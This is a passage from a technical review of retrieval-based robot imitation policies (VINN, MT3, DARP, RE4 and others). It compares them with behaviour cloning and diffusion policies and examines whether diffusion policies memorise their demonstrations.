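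On the cube task, the policy performed worse at larger angles when the cube drifted to parts of the palm where the fingers could not turn it. The policy probably had no suitable action to retrieve in those positions.

Behaviour cloning's zero success rates show that 30 demonstrations were too few for these particular networks. Because cloning never succeeded, the results can't show how its performance declines as conditions change.

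*Holo-Dex* (Arunachalam and Güzey, 2022) used a virtual-reality headset to collect 120 demonstrations of rotating an object in the hand and 30 of each of five other tasks. Nearest-neighbour retrieval on images succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 trials on each of four tasks, which were rotating an object, flipping an object, spinning a can and opening a bottle. Two kinds of network trained by behaviour cloning failed all 120 of their trials.

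Retrieval succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials on each of two tasks that required sliding a card or a pad of notes off a table. Arunachalam and Güzey attribute the failures to the lack of touch sensing. If the image looks the same whether or not the thumb is pressing hard enough, neither a better encoder nor more recordings will help.

The way these policies define an action may explain part of their success. In *Holo-Dex*, the policy finds the nearest recorded frame, looks up the hand pose that followed it, and commands

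a = s_next − s_now,

where s_next is that recorded pose and s_now is the hand's present pose. If a finger joint is 5° away from the retrieved frame's pose, the command includes a 5° correction. Errors in the hand's pose therefore don't add up, although the object can still slip. VINN's door-opening actions were relative moves without this correction, so the results with hands don't support the re-centring explanation for doors.

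Arunachalam and Güzey also tested the three in-hand tasks with new objects, using ten objects per task and five rollouts per object. Retrieval succeeded in 35 of 50 rollouts at rotating, 50 of 50 at flipping and 45 of 50 at can spinning. They report success on 7, 10 and 9 of the objects, respectively, which matches the rollout totals exactly if retrieval succeeded in either all five rollouts or none for each object. In that case, the effective sample size for each task is closer to ten than to fifty.

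They did not run the cloned networks on the new objects. They suspect that unusual colours and shapes caused the failures. An unfamiliar colour can mislead the encoder, whereas an unfamiliar shape may need finger movements that nobody recorded. Testing a familiar object in a new colour would have separated these two causes. The can-spinning task also worked well with a single demonstration, so it may have succeeded on new objects as much because the motion tolerates errors as because retrieval was good.

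### Bowls in new places

Zhou, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested VINN under the same conditions as other methods in *Train Offline, Test Online*. Their benchmark, TOTO, provides recordings for training and a shared robot arm for testing. Five institutions contributed the first policies and encoders. Jyothish Pari, VINN's first author, also co-authored the TOTO paper, so a poor implementation is unlikely to explain VINN's results.

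The robot had to scoop material from a bowl or pour it into a cup. The training data contained 1,895 scooping and 1,003 pouring demonstrations. Every test used an unfamiliar container and an unfamiliar material, such as mixed nuts. The container stood in a position used in the demonstrations for half the trials and in a new position for the rest. Each policy had 36 trials per task, and a trial counted as a success if the robot moved any material.

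| Policy and encoder training | Scooping success | Mean scooped | Pouring success | Mean poured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINN, BYOL | 63.9% | 7.89 g | 47.2% | 21.75 g |
| Cloned network, BYOL | 72.2% | 4.39 g | 66.6% | 20.22 g |
| Cloned network, MoCo | 83.3% | 7.42 g | 72.2% | 22.86 g |

BYOL and MoCo are two ways to train an encoder without labels. The first two rows are the closest match. The cloned network succeeded in three more scooping trials than VINN and seven more pouring trials. With 36 trials, either gap could be due to chance, but both are in the opposite direction to the door-opening result.

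VINN moved more material than the matched network when it did succeed. Dividing the mean mass by the success rate gives about 12 g per successful scoop for VINN and 6 g for the matched network, and about 46 g and 30 g per successful pour. VINN apparently either reproduced an expert's motion well or missed the container.

VINN was the best policy when the container stood in a place recorded in the demonstrations, but it did worse in new places. Behaviour-cloned networks with encoders trained on the benchmark's own images scooped about as well in new places as in recorded ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute VINN's decline to the way it takes actions from the nearest recorded trajectory.

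Recording the actions as target joint angles makes this worse. An action copied from a run with the bowl at the front left sends the arm to the front left, wherever the bowl is now. The spoon can therefore miss the bowl even if the encoder recognises it perfectly. Retrieval failed here because the memory contained no suitable action.

Scooping is also difficult for a policy that looks up one image at a time, because the spoon is above the bowl both before and after the scoop, so the image may not show whether to begin or stop. VINN and the cloned networks both executed 50 actions between observations, which reduces the problem. About 31% of the scooping recordings were failures. Zhou and colleagues removed these from the cloning data but do not state whether they removed them from VINN's. If the failures remained, VINN would copy them as readily as the successful scoops.

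The amount of data may explain why the two studies disagree. VINN's advantage at the cabinet came with 71 demonstrations, and TOTO had more than ten times as many. When Zhou and colleagues trained a cloned network on only the best 5% of the scooping runs, about 95 recordings, it succeeded 38.9% of the time, compared with 72.2% when they used the best quarter. They did not test VINN on the smaller sets, so we don't know how much data cloning needs to overtake it.

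### Moving a recorded motion to the object

Another kind of retrieval policy deals with new positions directly. It chooses one demonstration, moves the gripper to the same pose relative to the object as at the start of that demonstration, and replays the recorded motion. The second step is a calculation with poses, where a pose combines position and orientation:

T_test = T_δ · T_demo.

T_demo is the gripper's pose at the start of the recording, T_δ is the shift and turn from the object's recorded pose to its current one, and T_test is the gripper's new starting pose. If a mug has moved 20 cm to the right and turned by 30°, the gripper's starting pose moves and turns with it. The recorded velocities are expressed in the gripper's frame, so the replayed motion turns too.

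If the robot first aligns itself with the object, one recording can in principle replace the 1,000 needed to cover ten values for each of the object's two table coordinates and its rotation. Alignment weakens the guarantee, though, because the limit on the range of retrieved actions applies to the replayed velocities but not to the alignment movement, which a network or a motion planner computes.

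In *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*, Di Palo and Johns trained a network for the alignment step. Before each demonstration, the robot moved its wrist camera to random poses around the starting pose and recorded the displacement back to it. The network learned to predict this displacement from the current image and a goal image. A person spent no more than a minute on each object.

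Di Palo and Johns tested grasping, pouring, unscrewing and inserting, with some objects from classes that were absent from the demonstrations. Inserting a bottle cap allowed at most 4 mm of error. They compared the full method with methods that lacked retrieval, separate alignment or both, and concluded that it learned about ten times as efficiently. *DINOBot* (2024), a later system by the same researchers, keeps the method's three steps and uses a general-purpose vision model for retrieval and alignment.

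Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), with 3,450 rollouts on 70 objects. Four of their policies split the movement into an alignment and the motion that followed. These policies covered every combination of retrieval or a cloned network for the alignment with replay or a cloned network for the motion. The combination of retrieval and replay was called MT3. A fifth policy used a single cloned network for the whole movement.

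The first experiment varied the number of demonstrations per task from 1 to 50, with random object positions and rotations of up to 180° either way. With three demonstrations per task, MT3 did better than every other method with 50, on both familiar and new objects. Below ten demonstrations per task, splitting the movement into two phases was about ten times as data-efficient as using a single network. The gap narrowed as demonstrations were added. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single network to overtake the two-phase approach eventually, but it had not done so by 50 demonstrations. Each success rate is based on 36 rollouts with familiar objects or 24 with new ones.

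MT3's lead is not due to retrieval alone. Its alignment step uses a pose estimator that the researchers trained on a separate dataset, while the cloned networks had to learn spatial relations from the demonstrations and from simulated approach movements based on them. The comparison of the second phase is fairer because the researchers paired each method of producing the motion with both alignment methods. Replaying a retrieved motion also had the higher average success rate in that comparison.

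In the second experiment, the researchers divided 150 demonstrations among 10, 30 or 50 tasks. As the number of tasks rose, retrieval improved on new objects and got worse on familiar ones. According to Dreczkowski and colleagues, it got worse because the demonstration that best matches the object's shape may show it in a very different pose, while the one that best matches its pose may show a different object.

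However, each familiar object also had fewer recordings, 3 instead of 15. Dreczkowski and colleagues also compared 12 tasks with 50, using three demonstrations per task in both cases. Retrieval's success stayed level or rose, even though the number of objects per skill grew from three to five. The comparison is not conclusive because the two sets involved different skills, but it suggests that having fewer recordings per object caused at least part of the decline. The single cloned network improved on both familiar and new objects as variety increased. With 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks, it did about as well as with 600 over 12.

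### A thousand tasks from one demonstration each

Dreczkowski and colleagues then gave MT3 a single demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks, which involved 402 objects. Recording the demonstrations took 17 hours. The team ran each task twice, among 5 to 20 other objects and under varied lighting, and MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of these 2,000 rollouts. It succeeded in 68% of rollouts on 100 further tasks with new objects, each also run twice. The team did not run behaviour cloning at this scale.

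These figures might be worse under other conditions, for two reasons. The researchers turned objects by at most 45° from the demonstrated pose, the same range on which they had trained the pose estimator. The set of new objects also left out the insertions that required the most precision in the main set, such as a plug into an outlet, a USB connector into a computer and a coin into a piggy bank.

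Success depended strongly on how much error a task allowed. Wiping, stirring, placing and grasping succeeded more than 80% of the time. Insertions and other precise tasks were harder because replay cannot correct a starting pose that is a few millimetres off. Some tasks that allowed more error also failed because they depended on a small part of the object. The pose estimator sometimes failed to detect a kettle's spout and turned the gripper 180° from the correct orientation. MT3 could match the overall shape of a new cash register but could not find the card slot.

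Other failures happened because memory didn't contain the right motion. A new receptacle may need a slightly different pour, and MT3 has to choose one recorded motion even when the right one lies between two of them. Averaging recorded motions, as VINN does, could produce the intermediate motion, but it might also blend motions that should stay separate. Soft objects caused a different problem. Pushing a book into a backpack often failed because the book had to lift the flap, and a camera image doesn't show how stiff the flap is.

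An expert evaluator examined the failures on the 1,000 demonstrated tasks and assigned them to stages.

| Stage that failed | Share of failures | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the object from the scene | 19.5% | Transparent objects, clutter |
| Choosing the demonstration | 22.3% | Partly hidden objects, small parts that matter |
| Estimating the object's pose | 23.9% | Large changes of pose |
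| Remaining failures | 29% | Mostly a held object that sat differently in the gripper |

The shares add up to 94.7%, and Dreczkowski and colleagues do not account for the rest. They call the choice of demonstration the primary challenge, although pose estimation has the larger share. Neither dominates, and choosing the demonstration perfectly would have removed fewer than a quarter of the failures.

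MT3 also cannot correct its motion once its replay begins, even if the object slips. VINN observes the scene again at each step and can choose a different move if the handle is not where it should be. Dreczkowski and colleagues did not test MT3 with obstacles in the path of the recorded motion, but they expect that the replay would have collided with them.

### Regular use

The door-opening study, the two hand studies, TOTO and the thousand-task study all report research trials, and none describes a retrieval policy in regular use. In TOTO, an engineer supervised the runs, and someone had to put the nuts back in the bowl by hand. MT3's 2,200 rollouts are the largest test among these studies, but each task ran only twice. Two attempts can't show whether a task will still work after months of wear, or after someone knocks the camera slightly out of place. The studies also don't measure how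 often a person would have to step in during a working day. At MT3's success rate on demonstrated tasks, more than one attempt in five would fail.

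## Simulation benchmarks of retrieval, neural networks and hybrids

In a simulator, researchers can reset a scene instantly and run a policy hundreds of times. They can also change one part of a policy and repeat the same test. The drawbacks are that the physics is simplified and the demonstrations often come from trained policies instead of people.

*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost et al., ICLR 2026) compares plain lookup, averaging and behaviour cloning with a hybrid called DARP.

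### Correcting each neighbour's action

DARP finds the k recorded states closest to the current state s. For each neighbour i, a trained network f receives the recorded state sᵢ, the expert's action aᵢ and the difference sᵢ − s. It proposes an action for the current state, and the policy averages the k proposals:

a = (1/k) Σ f(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ − s).

Training minimises the usual squared error between this average and the expert's action.

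In the earlier example, the expert always moves the gripper half of the remaining distance to a cup. Suppose the cup is now 4 cm to the right, so the expert would move +2 cm. In the two nearest recordings, the cup was 2 cm and 3 cm away, and the expert moved +1 cm and +1.5 cm. A plain average of these moves gives +1.25 cm. If f has learned to add half of the difference in distance, DARP gets 1 + 1 = 2 and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which matches the expert's move. But +2 cm is outside the range of the neighbours' actions, so DARP lacks plain averaging's guarantee of staying within that range.

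### What the smoothing theorem covers

Pfeifer and colleagues argue that averaging over neighbours makes a policy smoother, and that a smoother policy makes smaller errors off the demonstrated path. They start with an ordinary network f(s) and add a penalty to its training error:

λ Σ wᵢ ‖f(s) − f(sᵢ)‖².

Here, s is a recorded state, the sᵢ are its recorded neighbours, closer neighbours have larger weights wᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages very different actions in similar situations. The theorem assumes that the expert's action is a twice-differentiable function of the state, which rules out abrupt changes such as stopping on contact. Under that assumption, the penalised network depends less on the particular data it was trained on, has a limited slope where recordings are dense, and accumulates error more slowly during a run.

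The last claim does not follow from the proof. The proof bounds the next deviation from the expert's path by cΔ + b, where Δ is the current deviation. The penalty reduces b but does not change c. If c is greater than one, as when a small tilt grows into a fall, the bound grows exponentially with or without the penalty.

A companion theorem relates the penalty to averaging. The actions assigned to the recorded states can be split into patterns, each with a roughness μ between 0 and 2. The penalty multiplies each pattern by 1/(1 + λμ), and averaging multiplies it by 1 − μ. With λ = 1, these factors are 0.91 and 0.90 for a smooth pattern with μ = 0.1, but 0.33 and −1 for the roughest possible pattern, with μ = 2. Averaging would therefore reverse the sign of the roughest pattern without shrinking it, so the two methods are nearly equivalent only for smooth patterns.

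This theorem also describes a simpler policy than DARP, in which the network takes only the neighbours' states as input. DARP's network can subtract the difference sᵢ − s from sᵢ to recover the current state s exactly. Its output could then depend only on that state, and it could compute any function that a behaviour-cloned network can, however jagged. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that DARP is smooth.

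### Scores in locomotion and manipulation

The locomotion tests use four simulated bodies. Hopper has one leg, Walker has two, Ant has four, and HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with two legs. A policy reads measurements of the body and earns points for moving forward. Each score is the mean of 100 runs.

| Policy | Hopper | Ant | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest action | 712 | −306 | 419 | −179 |
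| Weighted average | 1,704 | 847 | 1,485 | 1,946 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,314 | 2,376 | 2,658 | 1,063 |
| Cloning with the smoothing penalty | 2,794 | 3,869 | 4,371 | 702 |
| DARP | 3,546 | 4,383 | 4,894 | 5,515 |

Copying the nearest action was the worst method on every body. Averaging did better but beat behaviour cloning only on HalfCheetah, where the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly. Averaging may have beaten cloning there because a standard HalfCheetah run continues after a stumble, whereas runs with the other three bodies end when the body falls. That would limit the harm from a bad action, but it wouldn't explain why cloning did so badly on HalfCheetah.

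The fourth row is the most informative about retrieval, because the smoothing penalty affects only training and the policy consults no recordings when it runs. It achieved about three quarters of DARP's improvement over cloning on Ant and Walker, and about 40% on Hopper. Much of DARP's benefit on those bodies may therefore come from smoothness, which an engineer can get without retrieval. On HalfCheetah, however, the penalty reduced the score.

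DARP also beat behaviour cloning on every manipulation task that Pfeifer and colleagues report. The table gives success rates over 100 simulated trials with measured positions as input.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | DARP |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 54% | 85% |
| Close a microwave door | 29% | 45% |
| Turn off a stove | 28% | 43% |
| Stack two cubes | 47% | 72% |
| Thread a needle-like tool through a ring | 37% | 63% |
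| Place a square block on a peg | 46% | 62% |

The gains on the last three tasks were larger with image embeddings than with measured positions, at 31 to 38 percentage points. In a test where a real robot had to screw a leg into a small table, cloning succeeded in 44% of 50 trials and DARP in 92%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Both policies used diffusion networks in that test, so the result shows what retrieval can add to a diffusion policy.

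In a simulated comparison with fewer demonstrations, a plain diffusion policy beat DARP with a small network on two of three tasks. DARP with a diffusion network beat both on all three tasks.

Most of these demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. With human demonstrations of stacking, DARP's lead was 15 points, 60% against 45%.

### Where DARP's advantage comes from

Pfeifer and colleagues removed or replaced parts of DARP on the stacking task. Leaving out the neighbours' actions had only a modest effect, so the network seems to use neighbours more as reference points for working out an action than as examples to copy. DARP performed poorly with random neighbours, so the choice of reference points matters. The difference vectors contributed most. One variant replaced them with the current state, which provides the same information when combined with the neighbour's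 state, so the benefit of the difference vectors seems to be that they are easier to learn from.

DARP worked best with about 500 neighbours out of roughly 4,200 recorded steps, far more than anyone could inspect for each action. With only a few neighbours, it did worse than behaviour cloning.

DARP also did worse than cloning when it matched only the current state. It normally compares the last several states, giving more weight to recent ones, whereas the cloned network sees only one. Some of DARP's advantage may therefore come from using past states. Giving the cloned network the same past states would test this.

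The scores in the main tables also depend on how the researchers chose the settings. When they chose the training length and retrieval settings by error on held-out recordings, DARP scored 806 on Hopper and cloning scored 507. On stacking, DARP succeeded 31% of the time and cloning 12%. DARP still did better, but an engineer who cannot test many versions on the real task should expect much lower scores than those in the main tables.

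To see how DARP handles unfamiliar states, the researchers examined six rollouts from Hopper and stacking in which cloning failed and DARP succeeded. In all six, the state at which the two policies' rewards diverged was less likely than 99% of the training states, but its differences from its neighbours were not unusual. For example, an arm may be 1 cm from the nearest recorded path, while many recorded paths are also 1 cm from each other.

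This supports the proposed mechanism, but there were only six rollouts, and the researchers chose them because DARP had succeeded. Rollouts in which DARP failed might show the same pattern. In a stronger test, the cloned policy ran towards failure, and DARP took over from copies of the scene made every ten steps. DARP usually recovered, except from about halfway through the stacking run and 80% of the way through the Hopper run.

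Another group, Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026), obtained less favourable results for DARP in *Training-free Behavior Cloning*. They ran it on eight simulated tasks with image embeddings, 1,000 demonstrations and 300 rollouts per task. DARP averaged 52% success, while two large neural policies averaged 76% and 77%. It matched them on hammering but succeeded only 2% of the time on a nut task and 4% on stacking three blocks. Adang and colleagues were promoting a rival retrieval method, which averaged 73%, and may have tuned DARP less carefully than their own method. Even so, DARP's lead over simple cloned networks does not establish that it beats larger neural policies.

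### Why plain copying fails at locomotion

A hopping robot is unstable, so a slightly mistimed push changes how it lands and may leave it in a state unlike any in the recordings. A slow-moving arm that misses by a centimetre usually has time to correct the error using a new observation.

The stored points also cover the state space poorly. The standard Hopper state has 11 numbers, so a grid with ten values for each would need 10¹¹ points, while the Hopper memory in DARP's timing tests had 1,000.

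Retrieval can return the wrong neighbour because of its distance measure, even when a good neighbour exists. Unless an engineer rescales the state, straight-line distance combines differences in angle, in radians, with differences in speed, in radians per second. A speed difference of 1 radian per second then counts as much as an angle difference of 57°, even if the two affect balance differently.

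Adang and colleagues derive a bound that separates two sources of error. If a policy combines K neighbours hᵢ with weights gᵢ that add up to one, its error for a situation z is at most

‖J(Σ gᵢhᵢ − z)‖ + (β/2)ρ² Σ|gᵢ|.

The first term is the gap between the current situation and the weighted mean of the neighbours, multiplied by J, the rate at which the expert's action changes. In the second term, ρ is the distance to the farthest neighbour and β limits how quickly J changes. Copying one neighbour leaves the whole gap, while averaging several can cancel it only if the current situation lies between them.

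Adang and colleagues' method, Behavior Predictive Control, allows negative weights. In the cup example, weights of −1 and 2 combine distances of 2 and 3 cm into 4 cm, and moves of +1 and +1.5 cm into the correct +2 cm. The absolute weights add up to 3 instead of 1, which triples the second term, so this works only close to the recordings. When they replaced the signed weights with a plain average, mean success fell from 73% to 63%.

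A single observation is sometimes not enough to determine the action. In one of their tests on a real arm, the robot moved a bag from one plate to the opposite one, and the image halfway across didn't show where the bag had started. Their policy, which matches recent history as well as the current image, succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, while a vision-language-action policy without that history succeeded in 8.

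### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

Even perfectly matched neighbours are a problem if their actions are incompatible. Suppose a post is in front of a robot arm. Half of the demonstrations move the arm 10 cm to the left and half move it 10 cm to the right, and the situations look identical until the arm turns. The arm must move at least 6 cm sideways to miss the post.

With one neighbour, the policy copies −10 or +10 cm and misses the post. With three equally weighted neighbours, all three agree in only a quarter of cases. In the rest, the average is 3.3 cm to one side and the arm hits the post. With 20 neighbours, at least 16 must agree for the arm to miss the post, which happens about 1.2% of the time if each is equally likely to go left or right. Using more neighbours averages out errors in the recordings, but here it makes a collision almost certain.

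*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, separates the averaging of distinct strategies from the drift caused by a policy's own errors. More demonstrations of both routes can reduce drift but leave this average at zero.

The arm's position can sometimes determine which route the policy favours. Suppose the two routes have separated to 3 cm either side of the centre and the arm has drifted 1 cm to the right, so the recordings are 2 cm and 4 cm away. With the usual exp(−d) weights, the right-hand action gets 88% of the weight and the arm moves +7.6 cm, which clears the post. If the same distances are expressed in decimetres, as 0.2 and 0.4, the arm moves only about +1 cm and hits the post. The result depends on the scale of the distances, which in a camera-based policy comes from the encoder.

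DARP's basic version also averages its proposals. In the Push-T task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target and can often choose which side to push from. For this task, Pfeifer and colleagues replaced the average with a network that outputs several possible actions and their probabilities. DARP scored 70 and behaviour cloning scored 48, but the paper does not state whether the behaviour-cloning network could also represent several actions.

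DARP succeeded in 57% of trials, against 25% for cloning, in a maze where nearby positions need opposite actions. Position determines the right action in the maze, so a network can learn which neighbours to discount, whereas nothing in the observation at the post favours either side.

### Copying in new games and tasks

Copying demonstrated actions can be a strong baseline when a neural policy has had little chance to learn a task. In *REGENT*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) tested policies on simulated robot tasks and video games that were not used in pre-training. Their simplest policy, Retrieve and Play, copies the action of the nearest state in a few demonstrations of the new task. It matched or outperformed large neural agents trained on many other tasks, including versions of one agent trained further on the same demonstrations.

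The retrieval policy's memory contained demonstrations of the new environments, so they were not unfamiliar to it in the same sense. The result is evidence that lookup can adapt quickly to a new task, but not that it can handle situations missing from its memory. The researchers did add some disturbance by making the games occasionally repeat the previous action, which never happened in the demonstrations.

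REGENT is itself a hybrid. It blends a copied action with its network's output according to distance, as do the memory-consistent networks that several of its researchers had proposed earlier. The network takes as input the current state and the 19 nearest recorded states with their actions and rewards. The copied action has a weight of exp(−10d), where the distance d runs from 0 to 1, so the network's output has the larger weight once d exceeds about 0.07. REGENT consistently improved on plain copying. Without the blend, it performed like a random agent in new environments.

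REGENT had trouble with long games and with two new simulated bodies. In DARP's locomotion comparison, it also scored below behaviour cloning on all four bodies, with a score of −302 on Ant.

Retrieval policies in Minecraft copy longer stretches of a demonstration. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) presented an agent that finds a similar recorded situation and copies its actions until the agent's situation and the recording diverge in the embedding, then searches again. They described its performance as comparable to that of trained models, and a user could change the task by replacing the demonstrations. In *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2024) reported that the approach clearly beat learned agents in accuracy and in evaluations of how its behaviour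 looked.

### Pulling the robot back to the recorded path

A copied movement carries a robot forward but may leave it beside the recorded path. Li, Darwiche and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-aware Policy Imitation*, add a correction:

action = λ₁ · recorded movement − λ₂ · ∇d,

where d is the distance to the demonstration and −∇d points back towards it. If a gripper is 3 cm to one side and the correction removes half of the deviation at each step, the gripper is about 0.2 cm from the path after four steps. The policy blends such actions from several nearby demonstrations. A weighted blend could still average left and right, but with the nearest demonstration dominant the robot follows one route.

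Li and colleagues prove that the robot converges to the path. The recorded movement runs along the path and the correction points straight towards the path, so the movement does not interfere with the correction. The proof assumes continuous time, a smooth path and a robot that moves exactly as commanded. It covers only the gripper's position, so a block that the gripper is pushing could still end up in the wrong place.

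In their tests, the method scored 85.8 on Push-T with measured positions, against 82.3 for a diffusion policy. The evaluation used only about 11 starting layouts and three policy seeds, so the gap is weak evidence that the method is better. The method matched or beat the diffusion policy on six of seven other tasks and lost on the seventh, fitting a square nut over a peg, by 82% to 87%.

The distance measure had a much larger effect. In a can-moving task, success was 96% when the robot's position and the surroundings had equal weight, but 18% when the surroundings counted a hundred times as much. On Push-T with images, an encoder trained to reconstruct the image scored 88, while one trained with VINN's method scored 67. Li and colleagues suspect that VINN's encoder discards geometric detail because it is trained to ignore changes to the image.

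The researchers also tested robustness by adding noise to the agent's position in Push-T, and the score fell as the noise increased. On a real robot, the policy flipped a box in 39 of 50 trials. The researchers report that it coped with covered views and pushes, but they give no success rates for the disturbed trials and tested no other policy on the task.

### Shifting the motion to match the object

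*RE4* (Chawla and Shome, 2026) changes the recorded motion more extensively. Its policy estimates the object's position and orientation and retrieves a recording that matches whether the robot is holding the object. Before a grasp, it moves the recorded motion to match the object's current position and orientation. After a grasp, it adjusts for how the object sits in the gripper. For example, if the robot holds a nut 1 cm further along than the demonstrator did, the policy shifts the carrying motion so that the hole still ends up over the peg. It then plans a path to the start of the adjusted motion, replays a short part of that motion and repeats the procedure.

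The table gives success rates over 100 simulated trials with camera input.

| Policy | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a nut on a peg | Thread a needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest frame, VINN's encoder | 73% | 53% | 58% | 0% |
| Geometry-aware imitation | 90% | 48% | 51% | 0% |
| RE4 without adjustment or planning | 73% | 65% | 34% | 11% |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 84% | 75% |
| RE4, estimator trained on the demonstrations | 100% | 93% | 87% | 38% |
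| RE4, general-purpose estimator | 98% | 98% | 97% | 83% |

The third row gives results for the retrieval step without the adjustment and planning, so these two steps account for much of RE4's success. The results for the other retrieval methods are less reliable. With measured positions, Chawla and Shome obtained 28% for geometry-aware imitation on the can task, where Li and colleagues report 96%. Chawla and Shome used 200 demonstrations instead of 300 and blended only the gripper's position, copying its rotation and opening from the nearest recording. They also ran VINN with a single neighbour, so the first row does not show how well its averaging works.

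Unlike most of these benchmarks, RE4's include deliberate changes to the scene. From 75 starting positions far from the demonstrations, the diffusion policy succeeded on the nut task 12% of the time, compared with 97% for RE4 with the general estimator. The original starting area was only 5 mm wide in one direction, so the network had seen almost no variation along that axis before Chawla and Shome widened the area. On the can task, the diffusion policy did better than RE4, with 92% success to RE4's 85%. In Push-T, the diffusion policy largely caught up with RE4 from distant starts when it had more time.

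Adding one unfamiliar object to the can scene reduced the diffusion policy's success from 97% to 26%. RE4's success stayed at 99% with the general estimator but fell from 93% to 14% with the estimator trained on the demonstrations. Both versions used the same retrieval procedure, so the robustness must come from the estimator. The general estimator had learned from outside data and also received depth images, whereas the diffusion policy had only colour images and the demonstrations.

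A real arm then had to knock over an upside-down mug, grasp it and set it upright. With 20 demonstrations, RE4 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the diffusion policy in 12, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02). The diffusion policy performed poorly when the mug started far from its positions in the demonstrations.

In another simulated test, Chawla and Shome added a post to the can scene, which made 98 of the 200 demonstrations unsafe to replay. RE4 checked each retrieved motion, rejected any that would carry the can into the post, and succeeded in 74% of 50 trials. Success dropped sharply for RE4 without this check and for the diffusion policy, which had no such check. However, a program could also test the diffusion policy's proposed motions for collisions and sample again.

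## Whether diffusion policies replay their demonstrations

A diffusion policy keeps no recordings when it runs, but training may still store the recorded action sequences in its weights. The policy would then act like a retrieval policy whose stored demonstrations nobody can inspect. Several groups have looked for this by comparing the actions of trained networks with the demonstrator's.

### How a denoising network can memorise

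In the original diffusion policy, as lecture slides from the University of Washington (2024) show, the network outputs 16 actions and the robot carries out eight of them before the policy computes a new sequence. *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (2025) gives the noisy version of a recorded sequence A, at noise level k in training, as

Aᵏ = √ᾱₖ · A + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε,

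where ε is random noise and ᾱₖ falls from almost one to almost zero as k rises. The network's estimate of the noise therefore also gives an estimate of A.

With a finite set of recordings, the estimate with the lowest squared error is a weighted average of the recorded moves. Suppose three recordings pair indistinguishable images with sideways moves of +2, +1 and −3 cm. After rescaling, the noisy version of a move a is x = a + σε, where σ is the size of the noise. Each move aᵢ then has a weight proportional to exp(−(x − aᵢ)²/2σ²). For x = 1.7 and σ = 0.3, the +2 move gets 90% of the weight and the estimate is +1.9 cm. At σ = 0.1, the +2 move gets practically all the weight. As the noise shrinks, the calculation settles on one recorded move, and which one can depend on the starting noise.

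The formula is a kernel-weighted average like VINN's, but it uses distances between actions instead of images, and its kernel narrows until only one recording remains. Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, point out that a network that is large enough and trained enough therefore generates only its training samples. Demonstrations rarely contain the same camera image twice, so each image usually comes with a single action sequence, which the ideal network reproduces exactly.

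This argument applies only to images in the demonstrations. For a new image, the training objective does not determine whether the network should copy a recorded sequence, blend several or do something else, so researchers have to test which it does.

Robot policies have plenty of capacity to memorise. According to *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a typical diffusion policy has over 100 million parameters and learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations, and engineers usually train it until its error on held-out data is high. The paper illustrates memorisation with points on a star-shaped outline. A network with about 9.5 million parameters reproduced its training points when it had only a few, but recovered the whole star when it had 100,000. On similar outlines, large networks trained on few points sometimes filled in short stretches where those points lay close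 together.

### Thirty demonstrations of grasping a cup

He and colleagues then trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different position. The positions were evenly spaced around an empty square in the middle of the workspace. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. The researchers changed the scene in four ways.

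| Change | What they would expect from a policy that generalises |
|---|---|
| Cup between demonstrated positions | A path between the recorded paths |
| Cup moved slowly across the empty square | Some blending, with worse actions in the middle |
| Cup moved out of the fixed camera's view | Actions that get steadily worse |
| Extra objects, other lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog in place of a camera view | Worse actions, and erratic ones for the animal pictures |

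To measure copying, they defined a similarity score,

S = 1 − d₁/d₁₂,

where d₁ is the average distance between the policy's path and the nearest training path, and d₁₂ is the distance between that training path and the second-nearest one. If the two training paths are 4 cm apart, an output 0.2 cm from the nearer one scores 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95. An output halfway between them scores 0.5.

Only scores close to one are good evidence of copying, because any output on the straight line between two training paths scores at least 0.5, and the average along that line is 0.75. The score also depends on how far apart the training paths are. If they were 20 cm apart, an output 1 cm from one of them would still score 0.95, although a 1 cm difference may be enough to make the gripper miss the cup.

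In all four tests, the policy almost exactly reproduced a training sequence. When the cup was between positions, the policy's output closely matched one of the four surrounding demonstrations. With distractors, the score for the nearest demonstration stayed close to one, and almost all the close matches were to a single demonstration. Even the cat and dog pictures produced an action sequence close to a recorded one. The policy seemed to have one or two fallback sequences for unfamiliar images.

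The animal pictures replaced only the fixed camera's view, so the wrist camera could still provide useful information. In the distractor tests, the cup also stayed at a demonstrated position, so the demonstrations still included a correct sequence. The policy chose the correct demonstration in five of seven altered scenes and a wrong one in the other two.

The fallback sequences partly fit what Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers, whose outputs moved towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. But a diffusion policy that ignored its cameras should choose at random among all 30 demonstrations, because each is equally common in the training data. The policy instead settled on one or two, which suggests that the unfamiliar images still affected its choice, or that training had favoured certain sequences.

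The real-robot evidence covers only one task. Using one demonstration per position removed any ambiguity about which action was correct, but it also made the data as easy as possible to store as a lookup table. He and colleagues stress that the score measures recall, not correctness. A policy that drives the gripper into the table still scores 1 if a demonstrator once made the same movement there.

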